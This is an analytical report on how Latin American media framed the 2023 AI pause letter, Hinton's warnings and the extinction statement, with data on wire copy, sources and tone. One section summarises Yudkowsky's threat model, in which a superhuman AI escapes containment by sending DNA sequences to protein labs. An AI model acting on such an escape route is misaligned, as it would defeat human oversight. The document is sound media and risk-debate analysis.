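# How the Latin American press reported the 2023 AI pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement

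## The three warnings of 2023 and the ways a newspaper can treat them

Between late March and the end of May 2023, people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) gave three public warnings about it. The first was an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gave the second when he left Google. The third was a single sentence, signed by hundreds of people, that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three reached readers in Latin America, often in text that newspapers there took from foreign news agencies and papers. An editor could present the warnings as an emergency, a sales pitch, a diversion from more ordinary harms, or simply as statements by well-known people.

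### The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It is dated 22 March, and the press reported it on 29 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to halt immediately, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. Laboratories would spend the time writing shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing them. Work on AI in general could continue.

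GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model, a program that takes in text and images and writes text, and the most powerful AI system available to the public. The developer Willison (2023) recorded its launch on 14 March. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored around the bottom 10%, and acknowledged that it still invented facts. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT* (2025), so the threshold in the letter refers to a much earlier generation of systems.

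The pause letter gave its reasons as four questions. Should people let machines flood the public with propaganda? Should they automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilization? Readers in 2023 could already see the beginnings of the first two problems, while the last two concerned systems that did not yet exist. Two journalists could each quote a different pair accurately, and their articles would hardly seem to be about the same letter.

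Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a report for the American magazine Fortune, named Musk, Wozniak, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The institute later counted 31,810 signatures. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, written for Time, reported that the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had appeared on the list and then disappeared, and that the magazine could not verify every signature. Two days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff admitted that pranksters or worse had added false names after someone shared the letter before its embargo ended. They also said that institute staff had written the letter in consultation with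 Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and that the other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. Musk, whom both magazines named in their headlines, signed the letter but did not write it.

Hinton gave his warning in an interview with the New York Times. On 1 May, Metz (2023) reported in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton told Metz that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He saw no obvious way to keep "bad actors" from misusing the technology, and he opposed its use on the battlefield. He had also changed his mind about how the systems compared with people, and now thought they might be doing something better than the brain does in some respects. He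 had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked at Google.

Hinton also corrected the story the same day, writing on Twitter that he had left Google to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, which he said "has acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). Readers can use this statement to check later coverage, since any report that he quit to denounce Google describes something he denied.

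The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May. It asked experts to endorse a single sentence, which held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted 22 words and more than 350 signatories. This time the heads of three leading AI companies signed, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) confirms that Meta's leaders did not take part. The center checked each signature by email or personal contact and so avoided the embarrassment the Future of Life Institute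 had suffered in March.

The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message, and the organisers explain in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement proposed no pause, law or deadline, so Altman could sign it even though he had faulted the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) recalled that complaint with some amusement, since the new statement was only 22 words long and had little room for nuance.

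Four of these names did much to shape the headlines. Musk ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and he had co-founded OpenAI and been its largest early donor before leaving its board in 2018. After the pause letter he was reportedly backing a rival chatbot, "TruthGPT", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Altman ran OpenAI, whose product had set off the debate, and on 16 May he had asked a United States Senate subcommittee to regulate it. Hinton and Bengio had both won a share of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, the technique on which ChatGPT rests. Bengio also founded and directed Mila, a Quebec research institute, according to its *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). An editor who leads with Musk or Altman invites readers to wonder what the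 man stands to gain, a suspicion that is harder to raise about Hinton, who was 75 and had just given up his job.

### The newspapers

Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo dates from 1921. The Reuters Institute's *Brazil*, a survey of the national news market, describes it as one of the country's two leading dailies. Folha sued OpenAI in 2025 for copyright infringement and unfair competition, then dropped the case in late May 2026 after agreeing to license its journalism for use in ChatGPT. O Globo, in Rio de Janeiro, is the Globo media group's flagship newspaper.

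Clarín has the highest print circulation in Argentina, now only about 34,000 copies a day. Its digital subscribers matter more. It had 647,000 at the end of 2025, while its main competitor, La Nación, had 386,000, according to the Reuters Institute's *Argentina*. Infobae, online-only since its launch in 2002, runs editions for several other countries in the region. The Rio Times' *Infobae consolidates its position as news leader in Argentina* (2021) reports that 46% of 2,007 Argentines surveyed in early 2021 had visited Infobae in the previous week, more than any other news outlet.

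The Spanish newspaper El País, founded in 1976, opened its American edition, El País América, in March 2013 to cover Latin America. National editions followed in Mexico in 2020, Colombia and Argentina in 2022, and Chile in 2023, according to Nieman Lab. Editors fill each one with the El País stories they think will matter most to readers in that country. An article about AI on the Mexican or Colombian page may therefore come from a reporter in Madrid, and whether to call it Latin American coverage is partly a matter of taste.

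The same doubt applies to much of what the other papers print. Wire copy is text that a news agency such as Reuters, AFP, AP or EFE supplies and a newspaper prints with little change. A syndicated article is one that a newspaper buys or licenses from another, such as the New York Times or the Financial Times, and usually publishes in translation. For example, the San Juan Daily Star, in Puerto Rico, ran Metz's interview with Hinton under Metz's name, though in the original English. In both kinds of text, the judgements in the body come from someone outside the newsroom. The local editor chose the piece and may have rewritten the headline or cut the ending, and those choices are the only evidence of what the newspaper itself thought of the story.

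### Four treatments

Researchers who study the news call the angle a writer gives a subject a frame: what the writer calls the problem, who they think caused it, and what they suggest doing about it. Four treatments cover most of the ways a newspaper could frame the 2023 warnings.

| Treatment | What the writer does | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm reading | Presents the warning as a serious danger that readers should worry about | The writer states the danger as fact |
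| Hype reading | Presents the warning as serving the commercial or political interests of AI companies or their owners | The writer dwells on who profits |
| Distraction reading | Argues that the warning draws attention away from present harms such as bias, job loss, disinformation or concentrated power | The writer turns to harms that people already suffer |
| Relay | Reports who said what without judging it, usually from agency copy | Every claim has a named owner |

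An article's classification depends on whether the newspaper makes the claim itself or passes on somebody else's. The evidence is in the headline, the opening, the choice of people quoted and who gets the last word. The newspaper's own voice counts for most. If the writer's own sentences contain no judgement, the classification depends on the choice of sources. An article that quotes a fair spread of views is relay, however frightening some of the quotations are, while one whose sources all agree leans towards their reading.

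Two reports from outside Latin America on the extinction statement show how this works. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Vincent wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". The phrase is the reporter's own, so the opening clearly counts as alarm. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, began with the same statement but went on to call the graver fears "science fictionish". The only reaction she quoted came from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to hide data theft, wasted energy and bias. Goudarzi's own wording and her choice of source both present the statement as a distraction.

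The Los Angeles Times article is harder to place because it starts as a relay and ends as a hype reading. The headline is neutral, and the first five paragraphs, like most of the text, are relay. Towards the end, the writer cites Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist who found the center's funding opaque and suspected a link with AI executives' calls for regulation. The writer then compares this, in the newspaper's own voice, with Facebook's old habit of asking for rules in order to help write them. The article closes with the paper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that talk of an AI apocalypse is good marketing for someone in Altman's job. The web address contains the words "is it a marketing ploy", probably from an earlier headline.

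The end of an article can also mislead, because it may look like a verdict when it was only added late. Kahn's report on the pause letter closes with two critics, Bender and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. According to a note below the article, Fortune added both of them, along with two other reactions, in an update later on 29 March. A foreign editor who had copied the first version would have printed it without any critics.

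Now take two headlines, both invented for illustration.

- Invented: "Experts warn AI could end humanity"
- Invented: "The tech bosses who profit from fear"

The first headline attributes the claim to the experts, which suggests relay, but the opening of the article has to settle it. If the reporter starts with who signed, where and when, the article is probably relay. If the first line tells readers that time is running out, without attributing this to anyone, the article is an alarm reading under a cautious headline. The second headline has no source, so the newspaper itself is claiming that there is a motive. This makes it a hype reading unless the article is a guest column, in which case the opinion is the columnist's and the newsroom has only published it.

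### Several readings in one article

Critics in 2023 often made the hype and distraction arguments together. Narayanan told his followers on 29 March that the pause letter would fuel hype, make present harms harder to tackle and benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. An article that quotes him in full contains both readings, and a sensible count would include both and note that neither is the newspaper's own. Any figure for how often the press sounded alarmed therefore depends on whether the count covers each article as a whole or each person quoted in it.

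When Bender objected that the letter fed the hype around AI, she meant that it exaggerated what the systems could do. A hype reading, as the table defines it, also requires an interest that the exaggeration serves. Some of the sceptics in Roose's article thought the technology too immature to threaten anyone's existence, and a newspaper can print that view without accusing anybody of marketing. If the writer then directs readers' attention to biased or incorrect answers from today's chatbots, the article is a distraction reading. Otherwise it fits none of the four readings, and forcing it into one would distort the count.

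The institute behind the pause letter rejected the choice between present and future harms. The letter's first footnote cites the paper on the dangers of large language models that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. Bender replied that the paper had never been about AI that was too powerful, and that the harms she had in mind were concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information and natural environments. In its answers of 31 March, the institute listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among its own concerns and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". A journalist who made the distraction argument in April without mentioning these answers omitted a reply that was already public. The institute's reply may not have satisfied the critics, because they objected to where attention goes, and a sentence of reassurance does little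 to change that.

A hurried reader can easily confuse doubt about the pause with doubt about the danger. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher and entrepreneur, called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that only governments could enforce it, that governments do not understand the technology, and that people were already benefiting from new uses in education, health care and food. These are objections to the proposed remedy. His words in Kahn's report do not show whether he thought advanced AI was dangerous, so a headline such as "Experts split over AI threat" would misdescribe them. Altman could criticise the pause letter and later sign the extinction statement without contradicting himself.

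The extinction statement did not propose a pause, so a sceptic on 30 May could not repeat Ng's objection that a pause was unworkable. The sceptic had to dispute the danger itself, its place beside nuclear war, or the signatories' motives.

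## Before the letter: where Argentine newspapers got their AI news

The best evidence on how much of their AI news Latin American newspapers write themselves comes from Argentina. Sandoval (2024), a communication researcher at a university in Patagonia, collected articles from five Argentine news sites on 28 February and 1 March 2023 for *“Otra máquina le ganó al hombre”* ("Another machine beats man"). Newspapers reported the pause letter four weeks later.

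The sites included La Nación, Clarín, Infobae, Página/12 and MDZ Online. Página/12 is a progressive daily whose owner has ties to a trade union, and it supported the government at the time. MDZ Online started in the province of Mendoza and now has a national readership. For each site, Sandoval searched Google for the Spanish words for artificial intelligence, robots and automation, and saved the results until they stopped being relevant, usually after about 350. Página/12 returned far fewer, so he kept them all. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 1,263 articles. He measured the vocabulary and tone of the whole set by computer and hand-coded a sample of 295, with quotas for each outlet and section.

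Google's ranking therefore determined which articles were included, by criteria Google does not publish. The periods covered also differ widely, with Clarín's articles going back to September 2001 and MDZ Online's only to February 2019. The search words also brought in articles about factory robots and farm machinery. Sandoval gives a margin of error of five points for the whole sample, but for a single outlet it is about ten to fifteen, so small differences between newspapers mean little.

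### Who wrote the articles

Half of the articles whose setting Sandoval could identify were set in the United States. Under a fifth of all articles were set in Argentina or the rest of the region, and he could not identify the setting of another fifth. La Nación paid the most attention to local events, which accounted for almost a quarter of its items. Many of these items covered farming topics, such as a system that uses AI for crop spraying. The outlets wrote more than four fifths of their local stories themselves, but fewer than half of all their articles.

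| Outlet | Own work | Agency or other media | No identifiable origin | Articles coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Nación | 50% | 39% | 11% | 70 |
| Clarín | 39% | 31% | 30% | 71 |
| Página/12 | 56% | 13% | 31% | 32 |
| Infobae | 39% | 18% | 43% | 74 |
| MDZ Online | 42% | 4% | 54% | 48 |
| All five | 44% | 23% | 33% | 295 |

The 33% of articles with no identifiable source are the hardest to interpret. Infobae and MDZ Online, the two sites that never had a print edition, gave no sign of where almost half their articles came from. Sandoval suspects that many began as company press material, which staff then adapted to varying degrees. He cites the example of 22 February 2023, when Infobae and Clarín both announced that Spotify had launched an AI disc jockey. His inference is reasonable but weakly supported, because two reporters who each write up the same launch will also publish on the same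 day, and Infobae's article even carried a byline. The 33% firmly establishes only that a careful reader could not tell who had produced the text.

### From New York to Buenos Aires

A story about an open letter on AI by a reporter in New York or London goes first to a news agency or syndicate, and some of these suppliers also translate. The New York Times Licensing Group's *The New York Times en Español* (2018), a sales brochure for Latin American media, offered up to 40 articles a week in Spanish, some translated and some written for the region, on subjects including technology.

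Infobae became a large buyer of foreign journalism. In an announcement carried by the trade site Insider Latam, it said it had bought Spanish-language news and columns from the New York Times, along with articles from Fortune and Harvard Business Review. It already had material from the Washington Post and The Economist. In the announcement, Infobae cites its more than 20 years of history. The site opened in 2002, so the deal dates from 2022 or later and may not have been in force when the pause letter came out.

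An editor in Buenos Aires then picks the story or passes it over. If the editor takes it, the newsroom is usually free to rewrite it. Hernández Guerrero (2022), in *Journalistic translation*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that journalists treat a foreign news report as unfinished material. Drawing on research into news agencies by Esperança Bielsa and Susan Bassnett, she lists the commonest changes:

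- a new headline and subheading
- cuts to information the editor thinks unnecessary
- added background for local readers
- paragraphs in a different order
- a summary in place of the full text

Cutting an article, changing its headline or adding to it can alter how a warning reads. An editor who trimmed the Los Angeles Times article on the extinction statement from the bottom, to fit a page, would remove its suspicion that the warning was marketing and leave only the warning. Dropping "experts warn" from a headline would turn a reported warning into the newspaper's own alarm. Adding a paragraph from an Argentine researcher could push the article in any direction. An outsider can learn the most about the newspaper from this last change, because someone there had to decide whom to call.

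Newspapers alter opinion columns much less. The columns carry a well-known name, and copyright restricts what an editor may change, so newspapers generally translate them whole. According to Hernández Guerrero, the newspaper exercises control by choosing which columns to run.

Local newsrooms sometimes print foreign material unchanged. When Bolivia's La Razón began carrying a weekly New York Times supplement in Spanish, editors and designers in New York prepared it using the Times's layout and typography, according to World of Print's *The New York Times Launches International Weekly Edition In Bolivia* (2009).

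Finally, the newspaper places the story in a section, with or without a credit. More than half of the pieces that Sandoval found under "International" came from an agency or another newspaper. Company press offices send their announcements straight to the newsroom, so no foreign reporter has questioned the text before somebody there adapts it.

*Terrorismo en las letras*, a thesis at the National Autonomous University of Mexico on coverage of the November 2015 attacks in Paris, began when its author noticed Mexican dailies repeating the same paragraphs, figures and statements, usually from Reuters, AP, AFP or EFE. This initial observation is weaker evidence than a count, but it suggests that the Argentine pattern is not unusual.

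### Whose voices, and which fears

Businesspeople made up 42% of the sources in Sandoval's sample, and academics and scientists about a third. Officials from governments and international bodies made up 5%, and ordinary users 3%. Businesspeople were the most common sources in articles about the economy, everyday life and AI in general, while academics were the most common in articles about health, science and government.

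Some of this slant may have come from abroad, because a newspaper that runs articles from London and New York also runs the sources those articles quote. Sandoval cites a 2018 study of British media by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in which a third of the sources came from business, twice the share from academia.

Sandoval sorted hopes and fears using a scheme adapted from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, which pairs each hope about intelligent machines with an opposite fear. The hope that automation will make work easier (convenience) is paired with the fear that it will take jobs away (obsolescence), and the hope of dominance with the fear that machines will turn on their owners (revolt). He added a few categories that his articles required, including deception, which covers both passing off a machine's work as human and acting on false information from a machine.

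Three quarters of the articles in the sample mentioned some hope or fear. Of those, slightly more than half mentioned only hopes, a third mentioned both and 15% mentioned only fears. The most common hope was convenience, with 94 mentions, and the most common fear was obsolescence, with 48, followed by deception. Hopes outnumbered fears at every outlet, though by much less at Página/12 (1.3 to 1) than at Infobae (2.3 to 1). Infobae was the most hopeful of the five outlets, but it was also the only one where the leading fear was revolt, meaning robots taking over.

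The remaining quarter of the sample contained neither hopes nor fears. Many of these articles reported a product launch without discussing its consequences, or showed off what a program had made, such as La Nación's gallery of Argentine provinces as film villains. Sandoval thinks such pieces may make AI seem ordinary and so reduce anxiety about it. This is plausible, but he did not study readers.

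The hand-coded hopes and fears are better evidence of favourable coverage than the computer analysis of tone is. A language model rated 63,736 sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the average was 3.35. When Sandoval kept only the 1,513 sentences that the model rated with fairly high confidence, the average rose to 4.28. Much of that rise came from MDZ Online, which averaged 4.75 on those sentences, while the other four outlets averaged between 3.58 and 3.86.

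Sandoval also compared the vocabulary of each pair of outlets on a scale where 1 means the two use words in identical proportions. Every pair scored above 0.97. The closest match, at 0.997, was between La Nación, a conservative newspaper critical of the government, and Página/12, a progressive one that backed it. He concludes that their political differences hardly mattered on this subject.

The method exaggerates the resemblance, because all the articles were found with the same search terms and two writers can use "robot", "company" and "job" to argue opposite things. The similar choice of sources and the preference for hopes over fears support his conclusion better than the word counts do. González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, likewise found no systematic differences among twelve Spanish newspapers in the spring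 of 2023.

### Chile and the wider region

Comparable work in Chile by Pablo Valderrama and Martín Tironi appears in *Percepción* (2023), the public perception chapter of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA). They analysed 2,622 articles published between 2008 and 2022 in El Mercurio, La Tercera, La Cuarta and Diario Financiero. New products and company news dominated the coverage, which was enthusiastic and rarely critical.

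Valderrama and Tironi also built a dictionary of words that signal known problems with AI and counted how often they occurred. Privacy and cybersecurity appeared most often. Racial discrimination, insecure work and the lack of transparency in AI systems hardly appeared. Climate change came up often, but mostly because journalists presented AI as a way to fight it.

Several of the articles on robots denied any danger of machines overtaking people, with headlines such as "Robots will never surpass humans". Some of these also directly criticised catastrophic views of AI. Chilean readers had therefore seen such fears rejected before the warnings of 2023.

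The Chilean study's database held El Mercurio from 2008 but the other three newspapers only from 2020, and one of those is a financial daily. The researchers concede that their choice of newspapers may explain part of the business slant. They did not report who wrote each article, so the study can confirm Sandoval's findings on subject and tone but not those on agencies and press releases.

ILIA used software to classify 17,384 articles from twelve countries, published between late 2022 and May 2023. It rated 42% positive, 13% negative and most of the rest neutral. The mix of topics varied little between groups of countries, and ethics and harmful bias received no significant coverage. The period includes the first weeks after the pause letter, so the results are not a clean baseline for earlier coverage. The sample also lacks several important outlets that the researchers could not access.

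Brazil's share of negative articles was almost double the average. This does not necessarily mean its journalism was more probing. In *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, Ranieri judged the AI coverage in O Globo and Folha superficial and short on differing opinions.

Social media users were much more negative about AI than journalists. Across Argentina, Chile and Uruguay as a group, 9% of articles were negative, compared with 51% of the Twitter messages that ILIA classified. An editor there who wanted to run an alarming story would have found many people willing to share it.

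### What to expect of a warning from California

For an Argentine newspaper, a warning from California is foreign news, and the outlets wrote less of their foreign news themselves than their local news. In Sandoval's figures, 85% of the articles concerned events abroad, and 44% of all articles were the outlets' own work. If the outlets wrote four fifths of the local stories, those make up 12 of the 44 percentage points. The other 32 points are foreign stories, so the outlets wrote roughly 38% of their foreign coverage. Their share of articles about a Californian warning should be similar, and probably lower on the first day, when agency copy is the quickest to obtain.

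Most coverage would therefore likely relay the warnings without disputing them. Claims that the warnings were hype or a distraction would mostly appear in quotations or in columns from elsewhere, since a reporter needs to know the field to dispute a claim about AI unaided. Sandoval thinks it reasonable to suppose that Argentine newsrooms, like others, have cut their science and technology specialists, though he has no figures for it.

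A local journalist would most likely focus on jobs. The pause letter raised the question of whether to automate all jobs, and obsolescence was already the leading fear in coverage by La Nación, Clarín and MDZ Online. Infobae had more experience covering the letter's other concern, the loss of control. Party politics should make little difference to the coverage. If Página/12 attacked Musk's motives while La Nación took his warning at face value, that would depart from the earlier pattern.

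Tone is the hardest thing to predict from these figures. Before March 2023, the company heads who dominated AI coverage mostly promised convenience. Then some of them issued warnings. An editor who still led with the most famous businessman available would now print far more alarming stories without having become any more critical. MDZ Online had already published something close to this on 22 February, with a headline in which Elon Musk's "alter ego" revealed why AI can be frightening.

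## 29 March to 30 April 2023: the pause letter

The first Latin American reports on the pause letter were mostly agency copy, and they began with Elon Musk. In Peru, the television channel Latina published a Reuters story on its website on 29 March, *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* ("Elon Musk and others call for a pause in artificial intelligence"). The full headline ends with "risks to society" in quotation marks. The "others" included Bengio and Russell, who had advised the institute on the text, but they first appear in the eighth paragraph.

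In Venezuela, the regional paper La Verdad de Monagas opened its report of 30 March with "Elon Musk and hundreds of world experts". *Pause AI development* (2023), published a day earlier by the English-language Montevideo news site MercoPress, opened with "Elon Musk and many other experts", though its headline mentioned only "world's tech leaders". Both articles quote the same parts of the letter, and both quote Altman admitting that he was "a little afraid" people would use his product for mass disinformation or cyberattacks. Neither credits an agency, but the overlap suggests that both drew on one, probably AFP.

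None of the articles discussed here comes from Folha, Clarín or La Nación, so it remains unclear how the region's best-known dailies first handled the letter. Ribeiro's undergraduate thesis, *Inteligência Artificial Generativa (IAG)* (2024), compared coverage of generative AI in Folha and O Globo from December 2022 to June 2023. She found that Folha ran most of its stories in the technology section and tried to combine impartial reporting with criticism, while O Globo favoured the economy section and wrote about markets, competition between companies and the future of professions. Her findings cover the whole period and are not specific to the letter.

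### What editors changed

Papers rarely printed all four of the letter's questions. The Reuters copy in Peru kept the ones about propaganda and nonhuman minds, and left out those about jobs and the loss of control. La Verdad de Monagas and MercoPress left out only the one about nonhuman minds. Every outlet that quoted any of the questions included the one about propaganda, which was the easiest to imagine in a week when a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a puffer coat was circulating online. The Peruvian version also mistranslated the question about nonhuman minds, saying they might surpass people "in number, intelligence, obsolescence and replacement", which turns two of the letter's verbs into nouns and makes little sense.

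The Peruvian article also states that the Musk Foundation is the main funder of the Future of Life Institute. Reuters made the same claim two days later, then corrected it to say that the foundation was a major donor but not the primary one. Latina last updated its page in July 2024, and the original wording is still there. The error matters because a reader who suspected the letter was hype would look first at who funded the institute.

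El Cronista, an Argentine business daily, ran what looks like a reworking of the Reuters story, since it has the same line about Bengio as a "godfather" of AI and the same references to Europol and Britain. In the Reuters copy, Europol warned about phishing, disinformation and cybercrime, while the British government separately proposed rules for AI. El Cronista merged the two, so that Europol, a police agency, seemed to be drafting regulation.

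El Cronista got the request itself wrong, which was a bigger mistake. It reported that the signatories had sent the letter to OpenAI and wanted the company to stop updating ChatGPT for six months. They had addressed it to all AI laboratories and asked only for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The paper also put "the dangers to humanity of ChatGPT" in a subheading without attributing the phrase to any expert. Readers could reasonably conclude that a thousand specialists thought ChatGPT itself might destroy civilization.

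El Cronista ran a second article the same week, about Musk. It began with him lashing out at AI as "one of the biggest risks to the future of civilization", and presented the letter as the latest expression of that view. Further down, the writer acknowledges that Musk had made the remark months earlier. He had also called AI neither positive nor negative, and full of promise, but the article placed this after the warning. El Cronista's edition for Spain put the experts first. The web address of *Alerta IA expertos piden demorar el desarrollo de estos sistemas* preserves a headline without Musk, though the article's first sentence names him and Wozniak.

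The English-language Rio Times ran the most inventive headline, *Stop everything; artificial intelligence is out of control*. Costa put those words in quotation marks and attributed them to Musk, but they are not in the letter, and the article contains no statement by Musk that they could have come from. Costa credits the Brazilian site Brasil Sem Medo for his information, so the line may have started there. The report itself is fairly careful and quotes all of the letter's four questions, though it adds a fear that is not in the letter, that robots able to write computer code could become dangerously autonomous.

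Primicias' *Cinco amenazas de la inteligencia artificial para las personas* ("Five threats of artificial intelligence to people") did without Musk altogether. The Ecuadorian site put Wozniak at the head of the signatories and drew five threats from the letter:

- too little testing before companies release their products
- fake news
- the replacement of workers
- the absence of regulation
- companies that care more about profit than research

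Primicias based the third threat, to workers, on a misreading of the letter. It quoted the question about nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity, then applied the letter's demand that society not leave "such decisions" to unelected technology leaders to a company's decisions about replacing staff. Jobs were already a leading fear in coverage in Argentina, a neighbouring market, before the letter.

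### Local voices in Brazil and Argentina

Estado de S. Paulo, known as Estadão, asked Brazilian specialists about the letter, and they doubted that it would achieve anything. Romani (2023) published their answers on 30 March, and the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, a centre at a Jesuit university in southern Brazil, reprinted part of the article the same day. Romani's own tone was cool, and he put "notables" in quotation marks when he described the signatories.

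Reinaldo Bianchi, a professor at the FEI university centre, suggested looking at the history of nuclear weapons to see whether anyone had paused. He said companies and countries would keep developing AI because it brought profit and a competitive advantage, and because each feared that a rival would go ahead. Anderson Soares, who coordinates an AI centre at the Federal University of Goiás, doubted that China would stop, because it had a national plan to become an AI power by 2030. He said asking it to stop would be like asking Microsoft to give up Windows in the 1990s. Fernando Osório of the University of São Paulo compared the letter with campaigns to ban nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and "killer robots", and with climate pledges that nobody can guarantee.

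Their point about competition is strong, but the historical comparisons are less decisive. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did suspend nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, though they kept making weapons, and nearly every country has joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. Such agreements took governments years to reach and required inspectors to enforce, while the letter called for laboratories to stop at once. All three professors were assessing the proposed pause, and anyone who compares AI to the atomic bomb is unlikely to think it harmless.

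Another Brazilian, André Miceli, who runs the Brazilian edition of MIT Technology Review, was more sympathetic. In *Inteligência artificial* (2023), published by the magazine Crusoé, he called a pause prudent because nobody knew how the new technologies would interact. He said governments would have to assess and regulate the systems' effects on society, but he did not expect them to control how people write algorithms. Crusoé itself added that AI required immediate regulation and pointed to Italy, which had just blocked ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks.

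An editorial in La Voz, an Argentine daily from Córdoba that belongs to the Clarín group, took a similar line. *Inteligencia artificial un desafío humano* has no date, but it refers to "the end of last March", so it was published in April 2023 or later. The editorial writer thought the systems were still far from matching human reasoning and moral judgement, and worried instead about their effects on society, culture and work. As a remedy, the newspaper proposed five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted in May 2019, including transparency, continuous risk assessment and the accountability of whoever builds or operates a system. It warned that if people used the tools irresponsibly, the danger could be "as serious as it is difficult to define".

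### "Shut it all down"

On 1 April, Nakagawa (2023) of the Brazilian technology site Tecmasters summarised an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, lead researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted everyone to stop developing AI altogether.

The letter discussed AI that competes with human intelligence, while Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once a system becomes smarter than people. A laboratory might cross that line without noticing. Researchers could not read the arrays of numbers inside these systems, so they did not know how to make one care about human beings, or how to check whether it did. Science usually advances by trial and error, but he argued that with a superhuman system the first serious error would kill everyone and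 leave nobody to learn from it. Keeping the system on a computer would not help for long, since it could send DNA sequences online to laboratories that already made proteins to order.

AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that time, so a six-month pause would not be enough. OpenAI planned to have a future AI solve the safety problem, which he said should make any sensible person panic, and he said DeepMind had no plan at all. The weakest step in his argument is probably the claim that there would be only one attempt. Less capable systems might fail first, in ways that people could survive and study. How much that would help depends on whether those failures resembled the failure of a superhuman system.

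Nakagawa did not raise this or any other objection. She quoted nobody who disagreed with Yudkowsky, assured readers that he was not exaggerating and called one of his bleakest sentences "shocking, but realistic". She reported a consensus where he had written only that many researchers expected such an outcome. She also wrongly described his partner, whose email about a child's lost tooth he quotes, as a business associate. She ended by telling readers that the warning was definitely not an April Fools' joke.

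### The distraction argument

Readers of Portuguese could find the opposite case within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), four of the researchers behind the paper on language models that the letter cited first, published a reply on 31 March, and the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos had a full translation online by 3 April. They argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" directed attention to hypothetical risks and away from what companies were already doing. They listed three present harms:

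- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, for the profit of a few
- synthetic media reproduce systems of oppression and endanger the supply of reliable information
- power is concentrating in a few hands, which makes inequality worse

They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that safeguarding the very distant future is a leading moral duty, which they said lets its followers neglect people alive now. They also objected to describing AI systems as minds, because it encourages people to trust a chatbot's output and to blame the machine for its makers' decisions. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products do. They said they were dismayed by how favourably the press had covered the letter.

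Reuters covered the same quarrel on 31 March in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which reported complaints by researchers whose work was among the 12 items the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors and by then at the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told the agency. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also complained. She had argued in a paper that AI could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that it did not need human-level intelligence to make such dangers worse.

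Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation meant only that the cited author supported that particular sentence, not the whole letter. Citation normally works this way, but his reply does not fully answer Dori-Hacohen's complaint, because the sentence said that research had shown the "profound risks" of AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", and her paper was about systems without it. Anyone who read only the first Reuters story, which Latina ran, read about Musk and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who had signed the letter and thought its intention right, but not about this dispute.

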